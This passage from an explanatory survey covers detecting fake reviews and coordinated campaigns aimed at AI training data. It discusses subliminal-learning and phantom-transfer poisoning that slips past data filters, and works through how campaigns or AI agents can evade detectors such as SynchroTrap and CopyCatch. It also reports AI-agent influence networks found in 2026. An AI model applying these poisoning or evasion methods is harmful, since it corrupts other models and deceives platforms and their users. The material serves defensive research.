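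Detection is also less reliable on short texts. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's recall fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's recall rose to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged only 30 words. If machines wrote 1% of such reviews and a detector had 32% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about three-quarters of the reviews it flagged would be human-written.

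Judging all of an account's reviews together gives a detector more text to work with. In *TH-GNN*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) did this with fake reviewer profiles written by a language-model agent. The best text-only detector had an average F1 score of 0.716, compared with 0.825 for their own detector, which also used timing and the links between users and products. Their detector wrongly flagged fewer than 4.5% of genuine users, while the others wrongly flagged 6.8% to 12.5%. The lowest rate of fakes they tested was 5 for every 1,000 genuine users. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 6.8% of genuine users would flag 68 of them while catching at most five fakes, so its F1 score would be no higher than 0.13.

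### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator adds to text as the model writes it. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half.

In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of 7. If the watermark raised the share to 70%, about 140 tokens would come from that half, which would almost never happen by chance. A 40-token review with the same watermark would contain about 28 favoured tokens, but nearly 1% of ordinary reviews of that length would contain at least as many.

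Watermarking requires the model's operator to cooperate, so it does not apply when the attacker controls the generator, as Swarup and colleagues note. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the step that adds the watermark. An attacker who prefers a watermarked commercial model can have an unwatermarked model rewrite its output. In both cases the defender finds no watermark, just as with human writing. Watermarks can still help a company keep its own model's output out of its next training set.

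### Why "written by AI" does not mean "fake"

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not reliably separate fake content from honest content. Honest people use language models to translate, correct and shorten what they write, and paid humans can write propaganda without any help. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 reviews are fake, and that a model wrote 90% of the fakes and polished 30% of the honest reviews. A perfect detector would flag 900 fakes and 29,700 honest reviews, so only about 3% of the flagged reviews would be fake.

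Existing detectors already mistake human writing for machine text. Shill and Nandi describe earlier work in which light editing by a language model raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 6.8% to 40.9%. In another study, detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers. In Shill and Nandi's own tests, the detector RADAR flagged 37% of human texts after machine translation into another language and back. A developer who removed everything these tools flag would lose many contributions from people writing in their second language and still keep a campaign's human-written pages.

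Detecting machine-written text is a poor test of honesty because it shows only how the text was written, while a defender needs to know who is behind it and whether it is true. A developer may still have other reasons to limit machine-written text, such as avoiding repetitive training data.

### Poison that content checks can miss entirely

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that training data can change a model even when the data has no visible connection to the change, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than these numbers, then train a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The student begins to name cats as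 its favourite animal, although its training data never mentions cats.

The original effect depends on conditions that a web campaign would rarely meet. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained Qwen on numbers from another model, OLMo, and found no transfer for cats, dogs or tigers. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained all the weights, as pretraining does. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without one, compared with 9% before training.

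In a later paper, *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. So a backdoor can also pass through unrelated data, even when a filter removes both the trigger and the behaviour. But teacher and student again started from the same model, and the training in this experiment used the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a web page doesn't contain.

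#### A hidden preference that passes between models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a preference from one model to another without a shared starting model. They instructed a teacher model, Gemma 3, to favour a subject such as Catholicism while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They discarded answers that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable liking for it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 then named the planted subject when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

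| Planted subject | Random 10% of data removed | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|--|--|--|--|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filtering model was given the planted subject and an explanation of how the attack worked, but it caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Simpler filters had caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset. Paraphrasing cut the rate for Stalin by three-quarters and, in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call this effect marginal, which understates it.

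These results are the strongest evidence that inspecting content can miss poison, but the experiments differ greatly from a web campaign. By default, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers added clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for gibberish backdoors. If success also depends on the share in pretraining, which nobody has tested, the hidden poison in a few thousand pages among billions would have no noticeable effect. The more realistic victim is a developer who fine-tunes a model on a dataset that a stranger has published.

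Questioning the finished model can reveal poisoning that inspecting the data misses. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem in every case, compared with 30% for a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

#### Hidden signals in preference data

Choices between answers can also carry a hidden signal. In Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues' *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of that model, told to love a particular animal, judged which lists were better. Training the neutral model on these choices shifted its preferences towards that animal, although each comparison contributed only one bit. The effect varied between animals, and the judge picked the best and worst of five lists by calculating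 exact probabilities, which a person clicking thumbs-up cannot do.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which carefully selected subsets of an existing public preference dataset made several different models more sycophantic or misaligned. Such an attacker does not need to write any false records, but does need to choose which records the developer receives. The selection could be detected in the dataset as a whole. When the researchers searched for the instruction that best explained the recorded preferences, the result revealed the planted trait. For randomly selected data, the search almost always produced a generic instruction.

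Another defence examines how training changes a model's weights. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher model and compared the changes. Skills vary between datasets, but a hidden preference should push the weights the same way each time, so the method favours directions in which the average change is large relative to its variation. It recovered planted animal preferences with no prior information about what to look for. To use it on web data, however, a developer would first have to know which pages came from the same source, which a coordinated campaign hides.

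Most campaigns have little reason to hide their message this way, because fluent false claims already pass the usual filters and a propagandist wants human readers to see them too.

### What a campaign has to repeat

A campaign depends on repeating its message, which also gives defenders their best text signal. A thousand planted reviews change a model's output about a product only if they push in the same direction, so the claim must recur in some form, however much the wording varies. Software can look for the recurring claim with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. All three blender reviews above would probably be placed close together, although MinHash finds no overlap between the first and the third.

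Similar meaning is weaker evidence than copied wording, because honest owners of a quiet blender will also say that it is quiet. It is more useful for finding items to examine together than for concluding that any one of them is fake. Many campaigns still carelessly reuse templates, pictures or unusual promotional phrases, which take very little effort to check for.

*JARVIS* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that the Chinese retailer JD.com uses to check suspicious reviews. For each one, the system retrieves the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days, using both embeddings and exact words. It then adds reviews linked through the same users, devices or internet addresses, and a language model assesses the evidence.

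On the company's own test data, the new system raised precision from 95.3% to 98.8% and recall from 83.0% to 90.1% compared with the previous system. In live use, it found 27% more fake reviews and cut the time for manual checks by 75%. Leaving out the embeddings clearly reduced both precision and recall, so the text still helped detection. In a separate test, removing the users, devices and addresses reduced performance more than removing the related reviews.

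## What account behaviour and timing reveal

An account's history shows what it rated, when, and how far its ratings differed from other users'. Parts of this history take time or money to fake, whereas a language model can reword a campaign's text for almost nothing.

### Behaviour and wording on Yelp

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago, counting a review as fake if Yelp's filter had hidden it. Classifying reviews by word patterns was only 67.8% accurate. A classifier trained on Ott and colleagues' paid fakes was 53% to 55% accurate on Yelp reviews, little better than guessing.

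They then measured five aspects of each reviewer's behaviour. The table compares reviewers with at least one hidden review to those with none.

| Feature | What it measures | Reviewers with hidden reviews | Other reviewers |
|--|--|--|--|
| Reviews per day | The most reviews posted in one day | 75% posted six or more | 90% posted three or fewer |
| Positive share | Share of reviews with four or five stars | 85% were positive in over 80% of their reviews | Varied widely |
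| Rating deviation | Average gap from other people's ratings of the same business | 80% were at least 2.5 stars off | Most were within 0.6 stars |
| Review length | Average number of words | Most averaged 135 or fewer | 92% averaged over 200 |
| Self-similarity | Highest similarity between two of the reviewer's own reviews, from 0 to 1 | 70% were above 0.3 | 70% were below 0.18 |

A five-star rating can differ from other people's average by 2.5 stars only if that average is 2.5 or less. Therefore, many of the suspected reviewers were probably promoting badly rated businesses.

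The five features alone were 83.2% accurate for hotels and 82.8% for restaurants. The 86% reported in the paper's abstract for behaviour is the restaurant accuracy when word pairs are added to those features. The tests used equal numbers of hidden and visible reviews. At the natural proportion of 14% hidden reviews, a classifier with the same error rates would be wrong about more than half of the reviews it flagged.

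Mukherjee and colleagues also measured accuracy with each feature removed in turn. Removing either review length or the share of positive reviews lowered accuracy by about four or five points. Removing any other feature, including reviews per day, the only one related to timing, lowered it by less than two points. The two most useful features are now among the easiest to fake, since a language model can write longer reviews and a campaign can add some low ratings.

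### Labels from Yelp's own filter

Like the word-based scores, these figures measure agreement with Yelp's filter. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the filter may itself use behaviour. Yelp's *Trust and Safety Report 2020* describes software that analyses hundreds of signals from reviews, businesses and reviewers. In *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts*, McGee described a study that found the filter is harsher on extreme reviews and new accounts, and noted that some of the reviews it hides are genuine.

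If Yelp's filter hides reviews by people who post six a day, a classifier that counts reviews per day will agree with the filter whether or not those people are lying. The comparison would also be unfair to text analysis, because a word-based classifier's measured accuracy would fall whenever it caught a fake the filter had missed.

As a precaution, Mukherjee and colleagues left out features that filtering could have caused, such as a reviewer's number of friends, because people whose reviews are hidden attract fewer friends. This doesn't address the possibility that the filter may itself use behaviour to decide which reviews to hide. They also argue that the labels are trustworthy because odd behaviour correlates strongly with hidden reviews, but a filter based on behaviour would produce the same correlation even if it were often wrong.

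In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out a related weakness: any detector that learns from an operator's labels cannot find attacks that the operator missed when labelling. The methods below look for unusual patterns and do not need labelled examples.

### Bursts of reviews

The simplest timing signal is a sudden rise in activity. *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) divides each Amazon product's history into two-week periods and smooths the review counts into a curve. It looks for peaks in periods with more reviews than average, then marks a burst around each peak, extending it in both directions until the count falls back to the average.

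Suppose a product receives 52 reviews in a year, or an average of two per two-week period. Twenty fake reviews in one typical period would raise its count to 22, while the average for the year would rise only to 2.8 per period. If the campaign spread the same twenty reviews evenly over the year, it would add an average of less than one per period.

A burst of reviews can come from fraud or from a successful television advertisement. Fei and colleagues assumed that the reviews in a burst are either mostly fake or mostly genuine, and examined the reviewers to decide which. They checked how many of a reviewer's reviews fell in bursts, whether those reviews were all close together in time, and how many followed a purchase that Amazon could verify. A campaign could undermine the assumption by waiting for a genuine rush of customers and posting fake reviews during it.

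The reviewer checks also need accounts with more than one review, which rules out most of the reviewers in Jindal and Liu's Amazon data. For accounts with longer histories, a detector can check whether the same reviewers repeatedly appear in the same bursts. Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) studied this on the Chinese review site Dianping in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*.

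### Lockstep behaviour

Lockstep behaviour means many accounts acting on the same targets at nearly the same times. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that Facebook built for it. The detector looks for accounts that like the same Pages, the public profiles of businesses and other organisations.

CopyCatch treats a group as suspicious if it contains at least *n* accounts and *m* Pages, and all the accounts liked each Page within a time window of a set length. The window can fall on different dates for different Pages. Suppose the minimums are three accounts and three Pages, and the window is seven days long. The table shows the day on which each account liked each Page.

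| Account | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 91 |
| 2 | 3 | 43 | 95 |
| 3 | 6 | 44 | 93 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | never |
| 5 | 60 | 41 | 20 |

Accounts 1, 2 and 3 form a suspicious group because they all liked Page A within days 2 to 6, Page B within days 40 to 44, and Page C within days 91 to 95. They count as a group despite the long gaps between Pages. Account 5 liked the same three Pages but matched the group's timing only on B. CopyCatch also uses a looser rule that requires an account to match on only a set share of the Pages.

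Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues work through an example in which a group is suspicious if 20 accounts like the same five Pages within a week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts wants each one to like 100 Pages, for a total of 100,000 likes. The attacker can safely use all 1,000 accounts on the first four Pages. On each of the other 96, a twentieth account within a week would complete a suspicious group, so the attacker must stop at 19. That gives 4,000 + 1,824 = 5,824 likes, less than 6% of the goal.

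An attacker who distributed the likes more cleverly could get more than this simple strategy achieves. Finding the maximum is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, and Beutel and colleagues describe the general case as still open.

#### Repeated actions and shared addresses

An account can like a Page only once, but it can log in or upload photos many times. Facebook's SynchroTrap handles both kinds of action. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, explain how it works:

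1. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same target, or come from the same internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.
2. The system scores each pair of accounts by Jaccard similarity, as MinHash does for texts, with matching actions in place of shared word pairs. If each account acts ten times in a week and eight actions match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67.
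3. The system links every pair of accounts above a chosen similarity and treats accounts joined by a chain of links as one group.
4. It discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the cut-off at 200 accounts because nearly all the accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious.

Cao and colleagues think attackers act together because spreading their activity over time costs money. People who sell likes and followers often promise to deliver a certain number by a deadline, and they can use the machines they rent or hijack for only a limited time.

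### What the two systems caught

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed over 99% of the accounts as malicious. Facebook's other methods had missed about 1.9 million of them, though Facebook previously had no dedicated detector for two of the five activities SynchroTrap monitored.

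Staff also investigated 22 groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found deceit behind all of them. These labels are better than Yelp's because people checked the accounts instead of relying on another filter's decisions. But they show only precision, and neither study could measure recall on the live site because nobody knew how many campaigns the systems had missed.

The weekly number of accounts that SynchroTrap caught faking likes and follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000. Cao and colleagues suspect the system deterred attackers or deprived them of accounts, but the number would also fall if attackers had learned to avoid detection.

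Only five of CopyCatch's 22 groups used fake accounts. The other 17 used real people's accounts, mostly through malicious browser extensions. In SynchroTrap's sample of accounts that had installed rogue apps, 29% were fake. A hijacked account has a genuine age, history and set of friends, so it would pass a check on any of those. Lockstep detection can still catch it, because it compares what accounts do together.

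SynchroTrap's cut-off of 200 accounts is a problem for defending AI training data. In the MIT experiments, 200 false ratings were enough to shift a small model's answers. A campaign that used a separate account for each rating would need only 200 accounts, a group that SynchroTrap would discard or barely keep. If each account rated only one subject, CopyCatch would also miss the group, because it requires accounts to share several targets. The only timing evidence left would be a burst of ratings on that subject.

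### What AI agents can imitate

Someone who runs many AI agents can give each one a biography, a writing style and its own active hours. The agents can avoid standing out on three of the five features in the Yelp study by posting no more than one review a day, writing at length and not repeating themselves.

Ratings are harder to disguise because a campaign can change an average only by posting ratings that differ from other people's. But an account can hide its false ratings among ordinary ones. If it posts one false rating that is three stars off and nine ordinary ratings that are 0.3 stars off, its average deviation is 0.57 stars, within the range of most genuine Yelp reviewers. Some of the nine can be negative, so that its share of positive ratings also looks normal. The text costs almost nothing to produce, but at one review a day the account needs ten days to deliver one false rating.

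Agents can also avoid acting at the same time. Suppose two accounts act on the same ten targets, use separate internet addresses and choose each time at random. With a one-hour matching limit, SynchroTrap's similarity score would typically be:

| Period over which each account spreads its actions | Share of targets on which the two match | Similarity |
|--|--|--|
| 2 hours | 75% | 0.60 |
| 6 hours | 31% | 0.18 |
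| 1 day | 8% | 0.04 |
| 1 week | 1% | 0.01 |

A defender could raise the matching limit from an hour to a day, but honest people who follow the same news would then match more often too.

Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage that even an attacker with unlimited accounts can do. They prove an upper bound on how many accounts can act on one target without any two becoming too similar. With their example settings of one-hour windows over a week, the bound is about 2 × 10^49 accounts, which is too high to guarantee any practical protection, though the true limit may be much lower.

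Account age is harder to fake, because an attacker has to prepare accounts in advance, buy old ones or hijack them. Separate internet addresses also cost money, though the accounts that SynchroTrap caught in 2013 used about 1.2 million of them.

### Speed against concealment

A campaign can hide a fixed number of actions by using more accounts or taking more time. Take the earlier goal of 1,000 likes on each of 100 Pages, with the same CopyCatch limits, and use the price of $0.25 per account that Huang and colleagues assumed for leaderboard attacks:

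- With 1,000 accounts that all like every Page within a week, the accounts cost $250 and CopyCatch catches them.
- With 25,000 accounts that each like four Pages, the campaign can finish at once without forming a suspicious group, because no accounts share five Pages. The accounts cost $6,250.
- With the original 1,000 accounts and no more than 19 likes per Page in any week, the accounts again cost $250, but the campaign takes about a year.

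Detection therefore makes the attacker either pay 25 times as much or wait a year. At $0.25 per account, an attacker in a hurry would clearly pay.

A campaign has to slow down to hide a burst of ratings, because using more accounts doesn't change how many ratings the target receives. Suppose a target normally receives ten honest ratings a day, arriving independently, and a campaign adds 1,000 false ones. The honest daily count has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The table shows how many standard deviations above normal the count would be on a typical day of the campaign and over the whole campaign.

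| Length of campaign | False ratings per day | Excess on one day | Excess over the whole campaign |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 316 | 316 |
| 10 days | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 days | 10 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1 year | 2.7 | 0.9 | 17 |

If the campaign is spread over a year, it doesn't stand out in the daily counts. It is still obvious in the yearly total if the defender knows that honest ratings would have stayed at ten a day, but defenders rarely know this. A subject that goes from ten ratings a day to nearly thirteen may just have become more popular. The longer the campaign lasts, the more the defender depends on an accurate forecast of honest activity.

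How much an attacker loses by waiting depends on their goal. Someone selling likes has to meet a customer's deadline, someone betting on a leaderboard has to act before the bet settles, and an election campaign has to act before polling day. Someone who wants to place pages in a pretraining corpus can start a year before the next training run and lose little by going slowly. Timing signals that worked well against sellers of likes may therefore work much less well against a patient campaign to influence a model.

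### AI-run networks found in 2026

AI agents have already run networks of fake accounts. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times investigation, reports that groups in Iran, China and Israel built hundreds of agents from freely available Chinese models. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote the posts and coordinated the messages. Officials traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

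US intelligence, technology companies and security experts noticed the campaigns, which the report calls crude. It does not name the signals that exposed them, so readers cannot tell whether timing, text or other evidence was decisive. The sample is also biased towards careless operators, because nobody can investigate an undetected network.

The model's developer is one possible source of evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes two influence operations that the company disrupted, including an Iranian one that planted articles and posted comments in bulk. OpenAI can cut off users of its own models, but no company can shut down an open model that an attacker runs on private hardware.

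IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, told the New York Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Each working account therefore cost about ten times the purchase price. The company denies running influence campaigns and describes the project as defensive research. It also said that the agents' attempts to boost engagement with comments were not very successful.

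The Iranian network was much smaller, with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, according to *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a summary of Meta's findings by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group. The Instagram accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of them. SynchroTrap's 2013 cut-off would have discarded a group of 35 accounts even if their actions had been perfectly synchronised.

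A large operation can look small to someone who watches a single subject. In August 2026 X reported finding 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which 200 posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026). A defender who examined only the posts about data centres would have seen one in a thousand of those accounts.

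## What shared reviewers and targets reveal

Ratings form a network that links each account to everything it rated. A campaign can reword its reviews and spread them out over time, but every fake rating still links one of its accounts to one of its targets. If the same accounts rate several targets, those links form a pattern that honest customers rarely produce.

### Amazon products that bought reviews

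*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) is based on direct observation of Amazon sellers buying fake reviews in private Facebook groups. Most researchers have to guess which reviews are fake. A seller posted a picture of a product, a group member bought it and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. The researchers found about 23 such groups a day, which averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests per day each.

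From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 products from the groups. For comparison, the team chose 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same search results. Some competitors may have bought reviews elsewhere, so their labels are less certain than the buyers' labels.

The reviewers were real people who had bought the products, so neither a perfect detector of machine-written text nor a rule that counts only verified purchases would have caught them.

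He and colleagues built a network of products and linked two products if they had a reviewer in common. One of their measures, the clustering coefficient, is the share of a product's neighbours that are also linked to each other. Take four products:

| Product | Reviewers |
|--|--|
| Kettle | Ana, Ben, Cal |
| Lamp | Ana, Ben |
| Mat | Ben, Cal |
| Clock | Cal, Dee |

The kettle shares reviewers with the lamp, the mat and the clock. The lamp and the mat share Ben, the mat and the clock share Cal, and the lamp and the clock have no reviewer in common. Two of the three pairs share a reviewer, so the kettle's clustering coefficient is 2/3. Suppose a tent also has three reviewers, each of whom reviewed one other product that nobody else reviewed. The tent has three neighbours too, but no two of them share a reviewer, so its coefficient is 0.

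A single enthusiastic customer can also produce a high coefficient, because all the products that customer has reviewed are linked together. Other measures help to tell the difference, such as eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product's neighbours are themselves well connected. The coefficient and eigenvector centrality contributed more to the combined model than any other measures.

The team trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest. The metadata included ratings, review counts and the time between reviews.

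| Evidence used | AUC | Buyers caught | Competitors wrongly flagged |
|--|--|--|--|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Clustering and eigenvector centrality only | 0.879 | 78.7% | 16.8% |
| Metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network had the highest AUC of any single source, but chance could explain its lead of 0.016 over metadata. With about 840 products in the test set, each AUC near 0.89 has a standard error of roughly 0.013. Combining all the evidence produced a larger gain. He and colleagues write that network features were more accurate on every measure, but the text model wrongly flagged fewer than half as many competitors as the network model.

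UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* describes the combined model as 93% accurate. That figure appears to be the AUC, since the accuracy was 86%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of products, and products with purchased reviews made up more than a third of those in the study. If they made up only 5% of the products on a site, about 73% of the flagged products would be false positives at the same error rates.

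This is one reason He and colleagues would rather lower a suspected product in search results than ban its seller. Another is that a ban would give sellers a reason to buy fake reviews for their rivals.

#### Clusters without labels

A platform may not have a list of known buyers to train on, so He and colleagues took every review in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, about 11 million reviews of 65,000 products, and used an algorithm to sort the products into 20 groups by their metadata and network measures. Two of the groups together contained only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of all suspected buyers.

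However, the suspects came from the team's own classifier, since nobody knew which of these products had bought reviews. The classifier relies heavily on network measures, which were also the only measures on which the two groups stood out. The result shows that the two methods agree, but not how often either is right.

### Whether campaigns have to reuse reviewers

He and colleagues argue that network evidence is hard to fake. An ordinary product's reviewers come from millions of customers, but a seller who buys reviews must rely on the much smaller number of people willing to sell them. The same people therefore review many of the products whose sellers buy reviews.

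A simple calculation shows how much the size of the pool matters. If two products each draw *k* reviewers at random from a pool of *R* people, they will share *k*²/*R* reviewers on average. Products in the Home & Kitchen data had an average of 169 reviews, which gives:

| Pool of reviewers | Size | Reviewers that two products share |
|--|--|--|
| Everyone who reviewed in the category | 6.1 million | 0.005 |
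| Ten Facebook groups of average size, with no members in common | 160,000 | 0.18 |
| One Facebook group of average size | 16,000 | 1.8 |

People who buy a coffee machine often buy filters too, so honest products share more reviewers than they would if customers chose at random. Even so, the first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 400.

The pool may extend beyond the 23 groups. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups in July 2022. The researchers sampled their products from a few groups, which makes shared reviewers more likely. A seller who recruited elsewhere would probably look less connected to the rest.

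#### An attacker with new accounts for every target

The argument is much weaker against an attacker who opens accounts instead of hiring people. To put 169 fake ratings on each of 100 targets without reusing an account, the attacker needs 16,900 accounts, only slightly more than the membership of one average Facebook group. The targets then share no fake reviewers, and the campaign adds nothing to their clustering coefficients.

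The Facebook sellers couldn't do this, partly because each recruited from the same crowd without knowing whom the others had hired. A single operator can keep a list of which accounts have worked on which target.

Network evidence raises the attacker's costs because avoiding detection requires separate accounts for each target. At $0.25 per account, as in the earlier examples, a campaign with 100 targets would cost about $42 if it used the same 169 accounts for every target, and $4,225 if it used 16,900 accounts. Even the higher figure is cheap for a campaign of that size. On Amazon, each fake reviewer also had to buy the product, so a review of a $30 kettle tied up at least $30 until the refund, whereas giving a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up requires no purchase.

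New accounts have a weakness too, because they have no history. He and colleagues note that platforms are often wary of new users, and that their method can catch the experienced reviewers who get past such checks. An attacker can avoid linking targets by not reusing accounts, but then needs many accounts with little or no past activity.

That combination is useful, but it doesn't justify ignoring every account with a short history. In Jindal and Liu's Amazon data, 68% of reviewers had written only one review, so a site that ignored all such accounts would discard most reviewers' opinions.

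### Recruited reviewers in public data

Outsiders usually can't see the devices, internet addresses and payments that platforms can. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, tested how much an outsider could find from public reviews alone. Two of them had worked on the earlier Amazon study.

Their method recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products the researchers had also seen in the Facebook groups. The other 13 may not be mistakes, because those sellers could have recruited in places the researchers weren't watching.

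The 92.2% is recall, and the 87 matches show good precision only for the strongest cases. Neither figure measures how many honest reviewers the method would flag across the whole site.

The study's largest claim comes from applying the method to Amazon reviews collected up to 2023. It placed about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, inside structures that looked like coordinated recruitment. If the method wrongly included even 5% of honest five-star reviews, a substantial share of the verified-purchase reviews it flagged would be false alarms. A genuine customer can also review a product whose seller has recruited other reviewers, so a review inside such a structure isn't necessarily fake.

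The study shows that reviewer reuse was still visible several years after the first study, and that regulators or journalists could look for it without a platform's help. But its subjects were again people sellers had recruited through Facebook, not accounts that one operator had created and could assign at will.

### FRAUDAR and the problem of camouflage

An account that rates only the campaign's targets is easy to notice, but it can camouflage itself with ordinary-looking activity, such as rating bestsellers. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that this camouflage cannot mislead.

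FRAUDAR looks for a group of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them. It gives each possible group a density score:

density = (total weight of the links inside the group) / (number of accounts + number of targets)

The weight of a link is 1/log(*d* + 5), where *d* is the number of accounts that have rated the target. Links to popular targets count for less because a bestseller collects many ratings without any fraud. Adding 5 keeps the weight from becoming extreme for targets with very few ratings.

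Suppose 50 fake accounts all rate the same ten products, and each product also has 50 honest ratings. The fake accounts and products form a group of 60 members with 500 links between them. Each product has 100 ratings, so with natural logarithms each link has a weight of 1/log(105), or 0.215. The total weight is about 107, which divided by the 60 members gives a density of 1.79.

Now suppose each fake account also rates 20 bestsellers. Those links lead to products outside the group, so they change neither the top nor the bottom of the formula, and the density is still 1.79. The attacker cannot reduce it by adding links to other products, no matter how many.

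This works because the weights depend on the target's popularity, not on the account's activity. If the same formula instead gave less weight to links from busy accounts, increasing each account from 10 ratings to 30 would cut the group's density by about 24%. The attacker could then keep adding camouflage until the group no longer stood out.

The score also detects hijacked accounts, even though their owners' old ratings are real, because it counts those ratings like any other links to products outside the group.

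#### How the algorithm searches

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole network and takes it apart:

1. For each account and target, add up the weights of its remaining links.
2. Remove the one with the smallest total.
3. Record the density of what remains.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, then return the densest set along the way.

In a small example, every link has a weight of 1. Accounts 1, 2 and 3 have each rated products A and B. Account 4 has rated B and C, and account 5 has rated only C.

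| Removed | Links left | Accounts and products left | Density |
|--|--|--|--|
| Nothing | 9 | 8 | 1.13 |
| Account 5 | 8 | 7 | 1.14 |
| Product C | 7 | 6 | 1.17 |
| Account 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |
| Account 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The density is highest when only accounts 1, 2 and 3 and products A and B remain, so the algorithm returns that group. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links, so the method is practical for very large networks.

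#### What the guarantee covers

Removing one item at a time can miss the densest group, but Hooi and colleagues prove that the group it finds is always at least half as dense. If the densest group has density *g*, each member's links within the group must have a total weight of at least *g*, because removing a member with less would make the group denser.

Just before the algorithm first removes a member of that group, the whole group is still there, so this member's links weigh at least *g* in total. The algorithm removes this member because it has the smallest total of everything remaining, so every other remaining account and target also has at least *g*. Adding these totals counts each link twice, once from each end, so the density at that moment is at least *g*/2. The algorithm returns a set at least that dense.

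A fake group more than twice as dense as any honest group cannot escape detection completely. The algorithm must return a group denser than every honest one, and such a group must include at least some of the fakes. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. Very few detectors have this guarantee.

The proof also limits how many ratings a campaign can place, if fake ratings make up at least a set share of each target's total. For TripAdvisor data, Hooi and colleagues set that share at half and calculated that 50 accounts targeting 100 to 1,000 products would have to create fewer than 2% of the possible links between them to be safe. With 100 products, that means fewer than 100 fake ratings, or about one per product.

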